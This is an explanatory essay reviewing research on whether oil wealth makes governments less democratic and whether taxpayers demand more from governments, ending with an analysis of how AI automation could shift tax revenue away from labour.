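The new Sultan, Qaboos, ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies within days of taking power. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. He also kept increasing military spending, and in 1975 defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget. Oil let him pay for both soldiers and teachers, when a poorer ruler might have had to choose. The rebels had lost by 1976. British diplomats thought the new services were winning people back, but Oman's army had also improved and Iran had sent military help, so it's hard to know how much the services contributed.

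Oman could be a special case, given how much influence its British advisers had, so Eibl and Hertog looked for the same pattern around the world from 1950 onwards. They compared countries where a movement had seriously threatened the government with a weighted mix of unthreatened countries that had previously followed a similar path, over the next 15 years. In oil-rich countries where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment ended up 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Access to good health care and basic education also became more equal, while the results for primary enrolment were mixed. They found no consistent improvement where the threat came from separatists or where the country had little oil.

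These results support the idea that threats matter, with some reservations. The effect appeared for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, although there were few of those to study. Rebellions also don't break out at random, so threatened countries may differ from others in ways that the matching missed. And Eibl and Hertog didn't test the part of their argument that Equatorial Guinea illustrates, that oil rulers who face no threat treat people worse than rulers without oil do.

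If Eibl and Hertog are right, people can get a great deal from a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as they can credibly threaten to overthrow it. Threatening revolt is far more dangerous than withholding taxes, and although Omanis got schools and hospitals this way, they didn't get much say over how the Sultan ruled. Eibl and Hertog think oil rulers prefer welfare to political reform because it lets them keep control of policy. The benefits can last after the threat fades. Left-wing movements had virtually disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, but the government kept providing generous services, perhaps because taking them away would have given people a new reason to rebel.

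## Do countries that live on oil become less democratic?

Most countries that live on oil or minerals are autocracies. Prichard and colleagues found 29 countries whose governments raised less than 60% of their revenue from non-resource taxes, on average, between 1990 and 2010. Of these, only Venezuela, Botswana and Timor-Leste averaged at least 50 out of 100 for democracy over the same years, and 50 is a lenient threshold. Norway isn't among the 29, because it taxes its people heavily as well as its oil.

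The scores come from Polity, an index that rates how openly a country chooses its leaders, how freely people can compete for power, and how constrained its leader is. Nobody disputes the pattern, but there is disagreement about the political resource curse, the hypothesis that resource money makes these governments less democratic. One reason for doubt is that the Gulf monarchies weren't democracies before oil was discovered there either.

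### Comparing countries with one another

Michael Ross began the statistical debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). His data covered 157 countries between 1966 and 1997, according to Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*. Ross found that countries that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later, even after he adjusted for income, religion, earlier democracy and several other differences.

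Such a result can have other causes, though. A country with a weak economy looks dependent on oil even if it pumps very little, and bad government may have weakened the economy. Adjusting for income can also mislead, as in the research on schools, because Kuwait without oil would have been much poorer and perhaps no more democratic. In 2005 the political scientist Michael Herb estimated how poor oil states would have been without their oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2007) reports that he found almost no net effect on democracy.

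### Comparing countries with their own past

Haber and Menaldo had a more basic objection. The resource curse is a theory about what happens inside a country over time, but researchers had mostly tested it by comparing different countries at about the same time. So they collected data going back as far as 1800, which let them observe many countries before and after they struck oil. Venezuela, for example, discovered oil in 1917. It was then much like neighbouring Colombia. The two had been a single country until 1830, and both were poor, racially divided and authoritarian. Haber and Menaldo reasoned that if the two countries' politics developed in similar ways afterwards, it would be hard to argue that oil had made much difference.

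They published the final version in 2011. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, summarise its results for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight of them tended to become less democratic as resource income rose. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. In a statistical model of 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

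Comparing an oil country with its own past can give the opposite result from comparing it with a similar country without oil. Suppose a country scores 20 for democracy before it finds oil and 30 decades later, while a similar country without oil goes from 20 to 60. Oil looks harmless if we compare the first country only with its own past, because its score rose by 10 points, but it ended up 30 points behind the other country.

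It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame oil for a gap that existed before anyone drilled. Someone comparing the two countries today would do this if the oil country had always scored 20 and the other had always scored 60. The safest approach is to compare how much scores changed in oil countries with how much they changed over the same period in similar countries without oil, though someone still has to decide which countries are similar.

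Andersen and Ross object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country tests left out this comparison. The model of 163 countries did include countries without oil, but it assumed that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries, even though countries produced hardly any oil for most of that time. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

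Countries whose type of government never changes are a further problem. In their 2007 draft, Haber and Menaldo left out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait because they produced oil before independence, and Oman because its type of government had never varied. If oil's effect is to keep autocrats in power, these countries could be the clearest examples of it, but there is no change to measure.

### What happened around 1980

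Andersen and Ross went back to Haber and Menaldo's own data and split them by period. The table gives the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy in any one year, depending on how much oil it produced per person:

| | Under $100 of oil | Over $100 of oil | Over $500 of oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Countries with over $100 of oil per person became democratic at nearly the same rate in both periods, while the rate among countries with little or no oil more than doubled. A researcher who compared the oil producers only with their own past would therefore have found very little evidence that oil affected their chances of becoming democratic.

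Andersen and Ross think the explanation is that governments gained control of the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. This fits rentier state theory well, since rulers can't spend rent that goes to foreign shareholders.

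They admit that they can't prove it. Oil prices also shot up in the 1970s, and many of the countries that became democratic over the next two decades were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where dictatorships fell for reasons that had little to do with oil. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent (2016) point out in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* that the Middle East stayed autocratic, including its countries without oil. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences between regions.

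The size of the effect is also unsettled. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers the democracy score over five years by 1 point if the model puts the break in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it puts the break in 1984. They believe both figures are too low, because the model averages autocracies with democracies, where they expect oil to have little effect.

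O'Connor and colleagues ran one of Andersen and Ross's models on only the years after 1980 and found that more oil income went with more democracy. This result counts against Andersen and Ross, but it isn't quite a fair test. The model compares each country with its own average, so a state that had about the same oil income and the same dictator throughout those years adds nothing to the estimate. The earlier years are needed to show that such a state has fallen behind the rest of the world in democracy.

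O'Connor and colleagues also ran their own study of 61 oil producers between 1974 and 2008. They estimated the effect of oil separately in each country and averaged the results, which avoids assuming that oil has the same effect in Ecuador as in Iran. They found no robust long-run effect on the Polity score, civil liberties or political rights, although one version, which adjusted for non-oil income, found a negative effect on Polity.

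This is weaker evidence against the curse than it looks. Thirty-five years is a short time to detect slow political change in a single country. The method also removes whatever happened on average across the sample, which included only oil producers, so it would have hidden the effect if growing oil wealth had held all 61 countries back equally. The Polity tests also had to exclude nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

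### Measuring what governments actually receive

The theory is about where a government's money comes from, but most of these studies measure how much oil or gas a country produces. The two can differ a lot. Prichard and colleagues note that in 18 countries with good data, the correlation between resource income and the share of government revenue from resources was only 0.65 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

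They used a new dataset on government revenue in 188 countries, and had enough other information to analyse 159 of them between 1990 and 2010. The dataset's main advantage is that it separates taxes on resource companies from other taxes. International databases often combine the two, so a government funded by an oil company's profits can appear to be funded by ordinary taxes. Their figure for non-tax revenue includes all resource revenue and other income such as licence fees and income from state companies, but excludes foreign aid. It therefore covers more than oil, although every country that collected more than 10% of GDP this way was a major resource producer.

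Prichard and colleagues tried several statistical methods because each has known weaknesses. The simplest pools all countries and years. "Fixed effects" compares each country with its own average. "Difference GMM" looks at changes from one year to the next and uses earlier values to reduce the risk of mistaking effect for cause. "System GMM" does the same but keeps information about differences between countries. The "mean group" method estimates each country separately and averages the results, much as O'Connor and colleagues did.

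The next table applies their formula for long-run effects to their simplest models. It gives the eventual change in a country's democracy score, out of 100, if its government permanently collects an extra 10% of GDP:

| Method | Extra non-tax revenue | Extra taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −15.7* | +6.7 |
| Fixed effects | −2.5 | −6.3* |
| Difference GMM | −2.2 | −9.1 |
| System GMM | −18.8* | −8.4 |
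| Mean group | −13.7* | +7.4* |

An asterisk means the underlying estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, so chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero.

The long-run effects are large because small yearly effects add up. Suppose a country's non-tax revenue rose from Senegal's level, 1.5% of GDP, to Nigeria's, 22%. With the full set of adjustments, the system GMM model predicts that democracy would fall by about 6 points after a year. About 86% of that fall would carry over into the second year, when the extra revenue would take off another 6 points, and so on. The total, 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + …, levels off at about 43 points. The mean group method predicts a long-run drop of 31 points.

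Every method finds a negative relationship between non-tax revenue and democracy, but Prichard and colleagues go too far when they describe the evidence as strong across all of them. Fixed effects and difference GMM, which discard the lasting differences between countries, give small effects that could easily be zero. Prichard and colleagues reasonably argue that revenue and institutions change slowly, so a method that looks at yearly changes discards most of the useful information. Fixed effects estimates are also biased in short series like these. Still, a reader who distrusts comparisons between countries has little reason here to change their mind. The mean group method uses each country's own history, but it can't show whether revenue is changing democracy or the other way round, and further tests suggested that both were happening. Its result also mostly disappeared when Prichard and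 colleagues replaced Polity with other measures of democracy.

The evidence on taxes is much less clear. If governments become democratic because they have to bargain with taxpayers, higher taxes should go with more democracy, but some estimates are positive and others negative. Prichard and colleagues suggest that a government might hold elections first, hoping that people will then agree to pay, or that taxpayers might win democracy by refusing to pay, so that revenue falls just before the transition. High taxes can also be a sign of a well-organised state, and a well-organised dictatorship is hard to remove. Any of these explanations might be true, but with so many available, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the theory.

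These models hold taxes constant while non-tax revenue rises, so they estimate what happens when a government has extra money for patronage and police. They are weaker evidence for the leverage argument, which is that rulers stop listening when they no longer need people's taxes. Prichard and colleagues also found that more democratic countries generally got a larger share of their revenue from non-resource taxes. But that share falls whenever oil revenue rises, so the result can't separate the two explanations.

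### The countries that don't publish figures

Dictatorships tend to publish less data about themselves than democracies do. When a figure is missing, researchers usually drop that country for that year. In the studies Lall re-examined, this removed about 42% of the eligible observations on average.

Lall filled the gaps by multiple imputation. A computer program predicts each missing number from the available data, such as the country's income, its trade and its figures for the years on either side. It does this many times with some random variation, producing slightly different complete datasets. The researcher analyses each dataset and averages the results. If the predictions vary a lot, the final estimate is less certain.

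When Lall filled in the missing data, the results changed on both sides of the debate. Ross's 2001 study had left out many autocracies with little or no oil, which don't fit his theory well. Restoring them shrank the link between oil and autocracy by about three quarters, and once Lall also adjusted for region, the link was too small to distinguish from zero. The main model in Haber and Menaldo's 2011 article had left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that has never been democratic. With these restored, the apparent benefit of oil to democracy disappeared, and the harm that Andersen and Ross had found after 1980 grew by more than a third.

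That is good support for a curse that began around 1980, though it depends on how well the program estimates the missing values. Two thirds of the eligible observations in Haber and Menaldo's data were missing at least one value. A dictator who hides his accounts may also differ from one who publishes them in ways the rest of the data doesn't capture. But dropping these countries is usually worse, because it amounts to assuming that the gaps are random.

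Lall also rechecked a 2011 study by Kristopher Ramsay that tried to test more directly whether oil income makes countries less democratic. Ramsay used natural disasters in other parts of the world, which can raise the price of oil but could not have been caused by a producer's own politics. The 48 oil producers he studied became less democratic when these disasters raised their oil income, and the result held after Lall filled in the missing data. Haber and Menaldo doubt the method because the biggest exporters often respond to a price shock by pumping more oil, so their income depends on more than the disaster.

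Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combines the results of 29 earlier studies. O'Connor and colleagues report that it found a small negative effect of oil on democracy overall, a somewhat larger one in the Middle East and North Africa, and a positive one in Latin America. But Lall notes that 27 of the 29 studies dropped incomplete observations, a fault that combining them can't correct.

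The political scientist Thad Dunning explains the Latin American result by arguing that a government's need for taxes can be an obstacle to democracy where wealth is very unequal. In his account, the rich resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them. If the government has oil money, it has less need to tax the rich, so they have less to fear from an election.

### Propping up autocrats and undermining democracies

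Oil could make countries less democratic by helping autocrats survive or by bringing down democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) tested these two effects separately, using data on 166 countries. They classed each country in each year as either a democracy or an autocracy, then tested whether resource income as a share of GDP affected its classification the following year.

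The study compares countries with one another as well as with their own past. Because its measure of democracy is yes-or-no, comparing countries only with their own past would have excluded every country that never switched. That was half the sample, 58 permanent autocracies and 25 permanent democracies. Comparing across countries keeps them in, but other lasting differences between countries may then affect the results.

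Among autocracies, more resource income made democracy less likely. For an autocracy with Egypt's modest dependence on resources and a hypothetical 5% chance of becoming democratic next year, doubling resource income as a share of GDP would lower that chance to 3.8%. The effect is proportionally much larger in countries that already depend heavily on resources, such as Saudi Arabia.

Prichard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their revenue data. In a typical autocratic developing country, the yearly chance of becoming democratic was 4.2% if non-tax revenue was 2% of GDP, 1.6% if it was 10%, and about 0.4% if it was 20%. If those chances stayed the same for 20 years, the country's chance of becoming democratic in that time would be 58%, 27% and 8% respectively. The last figure is very uncertain, because few autocracies with that much non-tax revenue have become democratic.

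Wiens and colleagues found that dependence on resource income had practically no effect on how democratic existing democracies were. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States were all democracies before they had large oil revenues, so voters could see where the money went and object. But all the countries in their most dependent group, where resource income averaged at least a quarter of GDP, were autocracies, so we can't tell from these data how a democracy would cope with that much.

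Kevin Morrison argued in 2009 that oil makes all governments more stable, democratic or not. After filling in the missing data, Lall found that oil money prolonged dictatorships but made democracies somewhat more likely to fail, in both cases only since about 1980. In data from Ross's 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, the danger was statistically clear only for democracies with incomes below $5,000 a head. Lall suggests that richer democracies may be safe, but the estimate for them was about as large and much less certain, so the data don't show that they are.

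Prichard and colleagues estimated that a typical democracy's yearly risk of becoming an autocracy rose from 1% to 2% as non-tax revenue rose from 2% to 20% of GDP, though the difference could be due to chance. Venezuela counted as a democracy, on average, in their data for 1990 to 2010, but became openly authoritarian soon afterwards. One country can't settle the question, but Venezuela is a reason not to treat Norway as the typical case.

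The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Most of these datasets end by 2010.

### Towns with sudden windfalls

Comparing places within one country avoids some of the difficulties of comparing countries, because the places share a constitution, a national government and much of their history. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Fernanda Brollo and colleagues studied towns in Brazil, where the federal government gives towns money according to their population. The amount jumps at fixed thresholds, so a town just above a threshold receives more than a town just below it but is otherwise much like it. They found that the extra money led to more corruption and to less educated candidates running for mayor.

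Like oil revenue, this money didn't come from local taxes. Luis Martínez's *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* compares oil money with taxes more directly, using towns in Colombia. Some towns collected more property tax after officials updated the recorded value of land, while others received more in oil royalties when the price of oil rose. Property tax did more to improve local public services than the same amount of royalties. This is some of the best evidence that the source of the money matters as well as the amount, which had been hard to show by studying whole countries.

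Local windfalls also seem to help incumbents. Lall cites studies that found this in places including Iran and US states. Yet Haber and Menaldo cite research that found oil had no real effect on how democratic US states were. These findings are compatible, because a governor with oil money may win more elections but can't cancel them, and has no army to keep him in office if he loses.

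## Do people who pay taxes demand more from government?

A government with oil money may ignore people because it doesn't need their taxes, or people may demand less from it because they pay no tax. These explanations are hard to separate by comparing countries, so researchers have run experiments in which some people face a tax and others don't, or in which people hear different things about where public money comes from.

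### A new tax in Kananga

The only one of these experiments to use a real tax took place in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Kananga's province lost a diamond-rich territory in 2015, when the national government redrew provincial boundaries. The province's revenue fell by 40%, according to its finance minister, and the governor turned to a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid. This is close to the situation rentier state theory describes, in which a ruler short of mineral income has to ask the public for money.

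In 2016, tax collectors went to 253 randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of the city's 431, while the other 178 had to wait. The collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment on the spot. About 90% of owners owed $2 a year, roughly what a typical household earned in a day. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did.

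Violence later made one part of the city too dangerous to survey, leaving Weigel 356 neighbourhoods to compare. Where collectors came, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% where no collectors came.

The government had cancelled the elections due in 2016 and 2017, so Weigel measured political participation without using voting. His team gave 2,913 property owners a form for evaluating the provincial government, and they could submit it in a locked box in the city centre. The team also invited about two thirds of them to a public meeting with the finance minister. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in motorcycle taxi fares and lost time.

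In the untaxed neighbourhoods, 16% of people went to a meeting or handed in a form. In the taxed neighbourhoods, the figure was about 5 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 8 points. Weigel measured this an average of eight months after the collectors visited, and he saw no sign of the effect fading.

Some of this activity may have replaced other kinds. People in taxed neighbourhoods said they had less to do with their local chiefs, who organise some services in Kananga. The experiment introduced a tax where there had been none, so it can't show whether people who have paid tax all their lives would stop making demands if the tax ended.

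### Why people turned up

In taxed neighbourhoods, 86% of participants hadn't paid the tax, but neither had about 88% of all owners, so this is roughly what we would see if paying made no difference. Weigel also compared registered owners directly and found that those who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't. This is some evidence against the idea that paying makes people feel the government owes them something, especially since payers tended to be richer and better educated, which would normally make them more active. The estimate is imprecise, though, and payers could still be 6 points more likely to take part.

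Another explanation is that tax collection is a sign of a capable state. Residents have little reason to pay for a taxi to complain to a government that barely exists in their part of town. When officials arrive with tablets and receipt printers, residents conclude that the government may soon have money to spend and is worth trying to influence. People in taxed neighbourhoods did come to believe that the province knew more about taxpayers, collected more money and lost less of it to theft. The effect on participation also seemed larger in neighbourhoods that had seen little of the state before.

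However, people who lived just across the road from a taxed neighbourhood should have noticed the collectors too, and they were no more likely to take part than other untaxed people. Households that collectors visited several times were also no more active than those they visited once.

Weigel thinks bargaining fits the evidence best. Once an official has asked people for tax, they can offer or refuse to pay. At the meetings, 34% of comments explicitly linked paying tax to getting better government. One person complained that the government was doing nothing about the erosion threatening the neighbourhood, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining doesn't explain why people who had already paid also came, which is one reason Weigel thinks people were also responding to tax collection as a sign of a capable state.

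These explanations have different implications for a government funded by oil. If people respond to signs of a capable state, an oil-rich government could provoke just as many demands by building roads. If they respond to being able to refuse payment, a government that doesn't tax them gives them one less reason to make demands. The tax may not need to be large to have this effect. In Kananga, property tax brought in just under 5% of the province's revenue, so even a complete refusal to pay would have cost the province little.

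### Pretend taxes in Java

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) describes an experiment in Blora, a poor farming district in Indonesia. It depended mostly on transfers from the central government and was expecting substantial oil and gas money. In the three months before a local election in 2010, canvassers visited 1,863 adults in 93 villages.

Half the participants, the windfall group, received 10,000 rupiah (about $1) for taking part and heard that 80% of the district's income came from central transfers, natural resources and similar sources. The other half received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax, so both groups finished with the same amount. The canvasser then put the 4,000 rupiah on a board with 6,000 from elsewhere to represent the district's budget, so that taxpayers seemed to provide 40% of it.

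In the tax group, 81% said they wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76% in the windfall group. But saying so took no effort. Canvassers also gave everyone a postcard on which they could say that they were satisfied with the district government or wanted it to do better. To send it, people had to take it to a mailbox, on average ten minutes' walk away. Almost the same share returned the card in both groups, 78% and 79%.

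Paler also gave half of each group information about the district's real spending. People had guessed that about 55% of the budget went on services and programmes for citizens, but the true figure was about 30%. The next table shows the share of people who returned a card asking for better government minus the share who returned one saying they were satisfied, in percentage points:

| | Windfall group | Tax group |
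|---|---|---|
| No information about spending | 71 | 77 |
| Information about spending | 78 | 75 |

Without the information, the tax group was more critical than the windfall group by 6 points. With it, the remaining gap was 3 points, which chance could easily explain. If this result holds, publishing honest accounts could have some of the same effect as a tax, at least in getting people to complain. But it is only one result among many, and across everyone in the experiment the two groups differed by about 1 point.

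Loomas, Miske and colleagues (2022), in *PALER AmPoliSciRev 2013 Pxp7*, reran the analysis in Paler's published article, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), using her data and code. They reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, three precisely and four approximately. An online atlas of replications lists the attempt as "failed", which seems harsh. But rerunning the same data can only test Paler's calculations. Finding out whether people elsewhere react as they did in Blora would take a new experiment.

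### Oil, aid and taxes in Ghana and Uganda

For *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran the same experiment on representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans. They varied whether money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, then gave people a chance to take action to monitor how the government used it. About half did so, whatever the source. In similar experiments, members of parliament didn't expect more pressure over taxes than over oil or aid.

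Where the money came from made little difference to people. It seems unlikely that they ignored what the researchers told them about it, because they were more willing to act when aid went to charities and other non-governmental organisations than when money went to the government.

*Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, compares oil with aid in six experiments in the same two countries. Two were surveys, three took place in a laboratory, and one was a larger survey-based field experiment in Uganda. The team had predicted that people would demand more over aid than over oil money, partly because Ugandans believe a smaller share of aid is stolen. They found no difference in any of the six experiments.

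The Ugandan field experiment also bears on Beblawi's idea that people who live on oil money become undemanding. Researchers told people how much oil or aid money there was and what it could pay for in their village. This changed their beliefs about the money, but they were no less likely to make demands than people who hadn't been told. The result counts against the idea that knowing about a windfall is enough to keep people quiet. It is weaker evidence about places like Kuwait, where people have depended on oil money for decades.

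In the laboratory, people punished leaders more for misusing tax money than for misusing oil revenue or aid, though De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues call the difference modest.

### Feeling that public money is yours

People may make similar demands over oil and taxes because they feel that both belong to them, a feeling researchers call perceived ownership. The Omani and Bahraini opposition groups of 1966 felt this way about their countries' oil.

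Peru's government deliberately encourages people to feel that mining money belongs to them. Half of the income tax that mining companies pay goes back to the regions where they mine, and officials present it as compensation to local people. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, looked for districts where this mining money and local taxes brought in similar amounts, so they could truthfully tell some people that a budget of a given size came from mining and others that it came from taxes. Their interviewers surveyed 1,950 people in 32 communities in February 2024. They also told some of these people why the money belonged to people like them.

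With budget size held constant, people felt slightly more ownership of tax money than of mining money, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra message about ownership had a weak effect, and only when the money came from taxes. Even then, it didn't change what people demanded overall. They were no more likely to sign a petition for a meeting at which the mayor would explain the budget, or to give up a tenth of their interview payment to send the mayor a postcard.

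Alvarado and colleagues did find more interest in monitoring the local government among people who heard the message about taxes and then said they felt the money was theirs. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it is seriously flawed because people who felt that way were keener to hold the government to account even if they had heard nothing about the budget. Picking out such people afterwards makes the message look effective even if it did nothing. When the researchers compared the same group with people who had heard only the size of the budget, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

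Earlier laboratory work was more encouraging. Alvarado and colleagues report that de la Cuesta and his co-authors gave people in Ghana and Uganda a stronger sense of ownership, which made them more willing to punish leaders. But when the same team did this in a survey of Ugandans, it had no effect on behaviour in the sample as a whole.

People who demand more from government don't necessarily demand better government, either. Of the people in Peru who heard the ownership message, 65 sent the mayor a postcard. Among them, those who thought the budget came from taxes asked more often for things that would benefit only themselves or their own community, while those who thought it came from mining asked more often for things that would benefit the whole district. Alvarado and colleagues had expected the opposite. With so few postcards, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a mayor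 who answers requests for personal or local benefits with favours may end up practising the patronage that people usually blame on oil.

### Taxing people and telling them about taxes

The results look less contradictory next to what the people in each experiment actually went through:

| | What people experienced | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weigel, Congo | Officials registered them and asked for a real tax | 5 points more took part, at a cost of about a day's income |
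| Paler, Indonesia | Canvassers took back part of their earnings as a pretend tax | 5 points more wanted to learn about the budget, but no more returned a postcard |
| De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, Ghana and Uganda | Researchers varied the source of the money | No difference between taxes, oil and aid |
| Alvarado and colleagues, Peru | Interviewers told them where the budget came from and, in some cases, why it was theirs | No overall effect on demands from telling people that tax money was theirs |

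Congo was the only place where people gained something they could refuse to hand over. A Ghanaian who hears that a budget comes from taxes owes the same tax as before and has no new threat to make. Paler's pretend tax didn't make people feel more powerful either. In the tax group, 76% thought citizens could get the district government to do what they wanted, about the same as the 78% in the windfall group. The weak results in the other countries are therefore compatible with Weigel's bargaining explanation. But we can't be sure that this is the reason, because only one experiment used a real tax and Kananga differs from the other places in many ways.

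Another possibility is that many people don't notice the taxes they already pay. Shops include value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, in their prices, so customers may never think about it. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues suggest that this may be why Ghanaians and Ugandans treat tax revenue much like oil revenue or aid. In Peru, interviewers asked people which of five taxes, including sales tax, they had paid in the past year. Among those who had heard nothing about the budget, 42% said they had paid none. The message about owning tax money made people feel more ownership only if they knew they had paid at least two of the taxes.

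If people respond only to taxes they notice, a government that sends every household a bill might get far more complaints than one that relies equally on taxes but raises the same amount through VAT. Cross-country studies that add all non-resource taxes together would not show this difference. Both governments would still need people to have money to spend, however, so a tax that people don't notice can leave a government dependent on its citizens without giving them much reason to speak up.

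Most people in these experiments pay little direct tax, so the results may not carry over to rich countries, where income tax takes a noticeable share of most wages. Workers there may care more about public spending as a result, or may be so used to the tax that it no longer has much effect. Ingrid Hoem Sjursen tested part of this in an online experiment with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. According to Alvarado and colleagues, taxation made people more willing to punish a leader, but only if they had earned the money and held it before it was taxed. That suggests that tax an employer deducts before payday could provoke people less than a bill for the same amount.

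### Whether governments respond

None of these experiments measured whether governments gave people what they asked for. Weigel explains that this would have been difficult in Kananga because the government provides most services to areas larger than one neighbourhood, so a new road or clinic would often benefit taxed and untaxed people alike, and because budgets take a long time to change. The closest evidence comes from the Ghanaian and Ugandan members of parliament, who reported how much pressure they expected but not what they would do about it.

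This gap is large because the leverage argument is mainly about how governments behave. Alvarado and colleagues note that leaders may respond to demands only if they depend on citizens for revenue and citizens can credibly threaten not to pay. In the Colombian towns, property tax improved services more than oil royalties did. That is better evidence of how governments behave than any of the experiments provide, though it can't show whether taxpayers' demands were the reason.

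Weigel suggests that some governments may anticipate these demands and avoid them. Everyone the collectors register becomes more likely to make demands, including the great majority who don't pay, so a ruler faces many more demands in return for little revenue. Taxes on trade or consumption provoke less of a reaction, which could be one reason many autocracies in poor countries make so little use of property and income taxes. In Kananga, though, the provincial government seemed pleased with the results. It suspended tax collection in 2017 because of the violence and resumed it in 2018.

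## How far would AI change where government money comes from?

Governments in rich countries get most of their money by taxing what people earn and spend. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, tax revenue averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest on record. OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the make-up for 2023, the latest year with final figures for every member. The table shows each tax as a percentage of all tax revenue:

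| | OECD average | United States | Germany | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 57.2 | 23.0 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 0.2 | 22.2 |
| VAT and other taxes on spending | 31.3 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Company profits | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 28.8 |
| Property and other | 7.7 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

Income tax and social security contributions together bring in almost half of tax revenue on average. Most of that comes from wages, though income tax also applies to investment income and capital gains. Taxes on spending, which also depend largely on wages, bring in nearly another third. Companies pay about 12%. Norway's figure is much higher because its oil companies pay so much tax.

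### If labour's share halves

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital get 40. The government takes 35% of labour income and 20% of capital income, which gives it 21 + 8 = 29. Workers pay 72% of that. Then AI takes over so much work that labour's share falls to 30%:

| | Labour's share 60%, output 100 | Labour's share 30%, output 100 | Labour's share 30%, output 118 | Labour's share 30%, output 200 |
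|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 21 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 14 | 16.6 | 28 |
| Total | 29 | 24.5 | 29 | 49 |
| Labour's part of the total | 72% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

With no growth, the government loses about a sixth of its revenue. Output has to grow by about 18% to bring revenue back to 29, and by then workers earn 35.5 in total, down from 60. Even 29 may not be enough, since people who have lost their jobs claim benefits. The government could also restore its revenue without growth by raising the tax on capital from 20% to about 26%, provided the owners didn't move their capital abroad.

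Growth can restore government revenue without restoring workers' share of it. If output doubles, workers earn 60 and pay 21 in tax, as they did at the start. They are no poorer, but they have less leverage as taxpayers, because withholding a quarter of that tax would now reduce government revenue by 11% instead of 18%.

### A European estimate

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, did a much fuller version of this calculation for the 27 countries of the European Union. They put the average tax rate at 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income, close to the rates in the example above. Their model economy has a private sector and a tax-funded public-service sector, which covers health, education, administration and defence. In the model, AI lets machines take over some tasks from workers, at first cutting the cost of each task by 20%.

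In the main scenario, the share of tasks that machines do rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and by 2.5 points in public services. Tax rates stay the same and nobody becomes unemployed. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price.

The result depends on what happens to public services. As people get richer they want better hospitals and schools, and the government can either keep up with that demand or freeze services at today's level. The table gives the change in the budget deficit, before interest payments, as a percentage of everything the economy produces:

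| Extra tasks done by machines, private / public (percentage points) | Economic growth if services keep up | Change in deficit if services keep up | Change in deficit if the government freezes services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 | 2.2% | +0.17 | −0.31 |
| 5 / 2.5 | 12.3% | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 10 / 5 | 28.0% | +1.77 | −3.11 |

Most of the 0.87 comes from income shifting from workers to capital. Workers' share of income starts at 51.9% and falls by about 4.5 points, and the government taxes the income that shifts at a rate 17.4 points lower than before. Multiplying the shift by the difference in tax rates gives 0.79. The rest arises because wages rise by 2.8% and public services, which depend heavily on people, become relatively more expensive.

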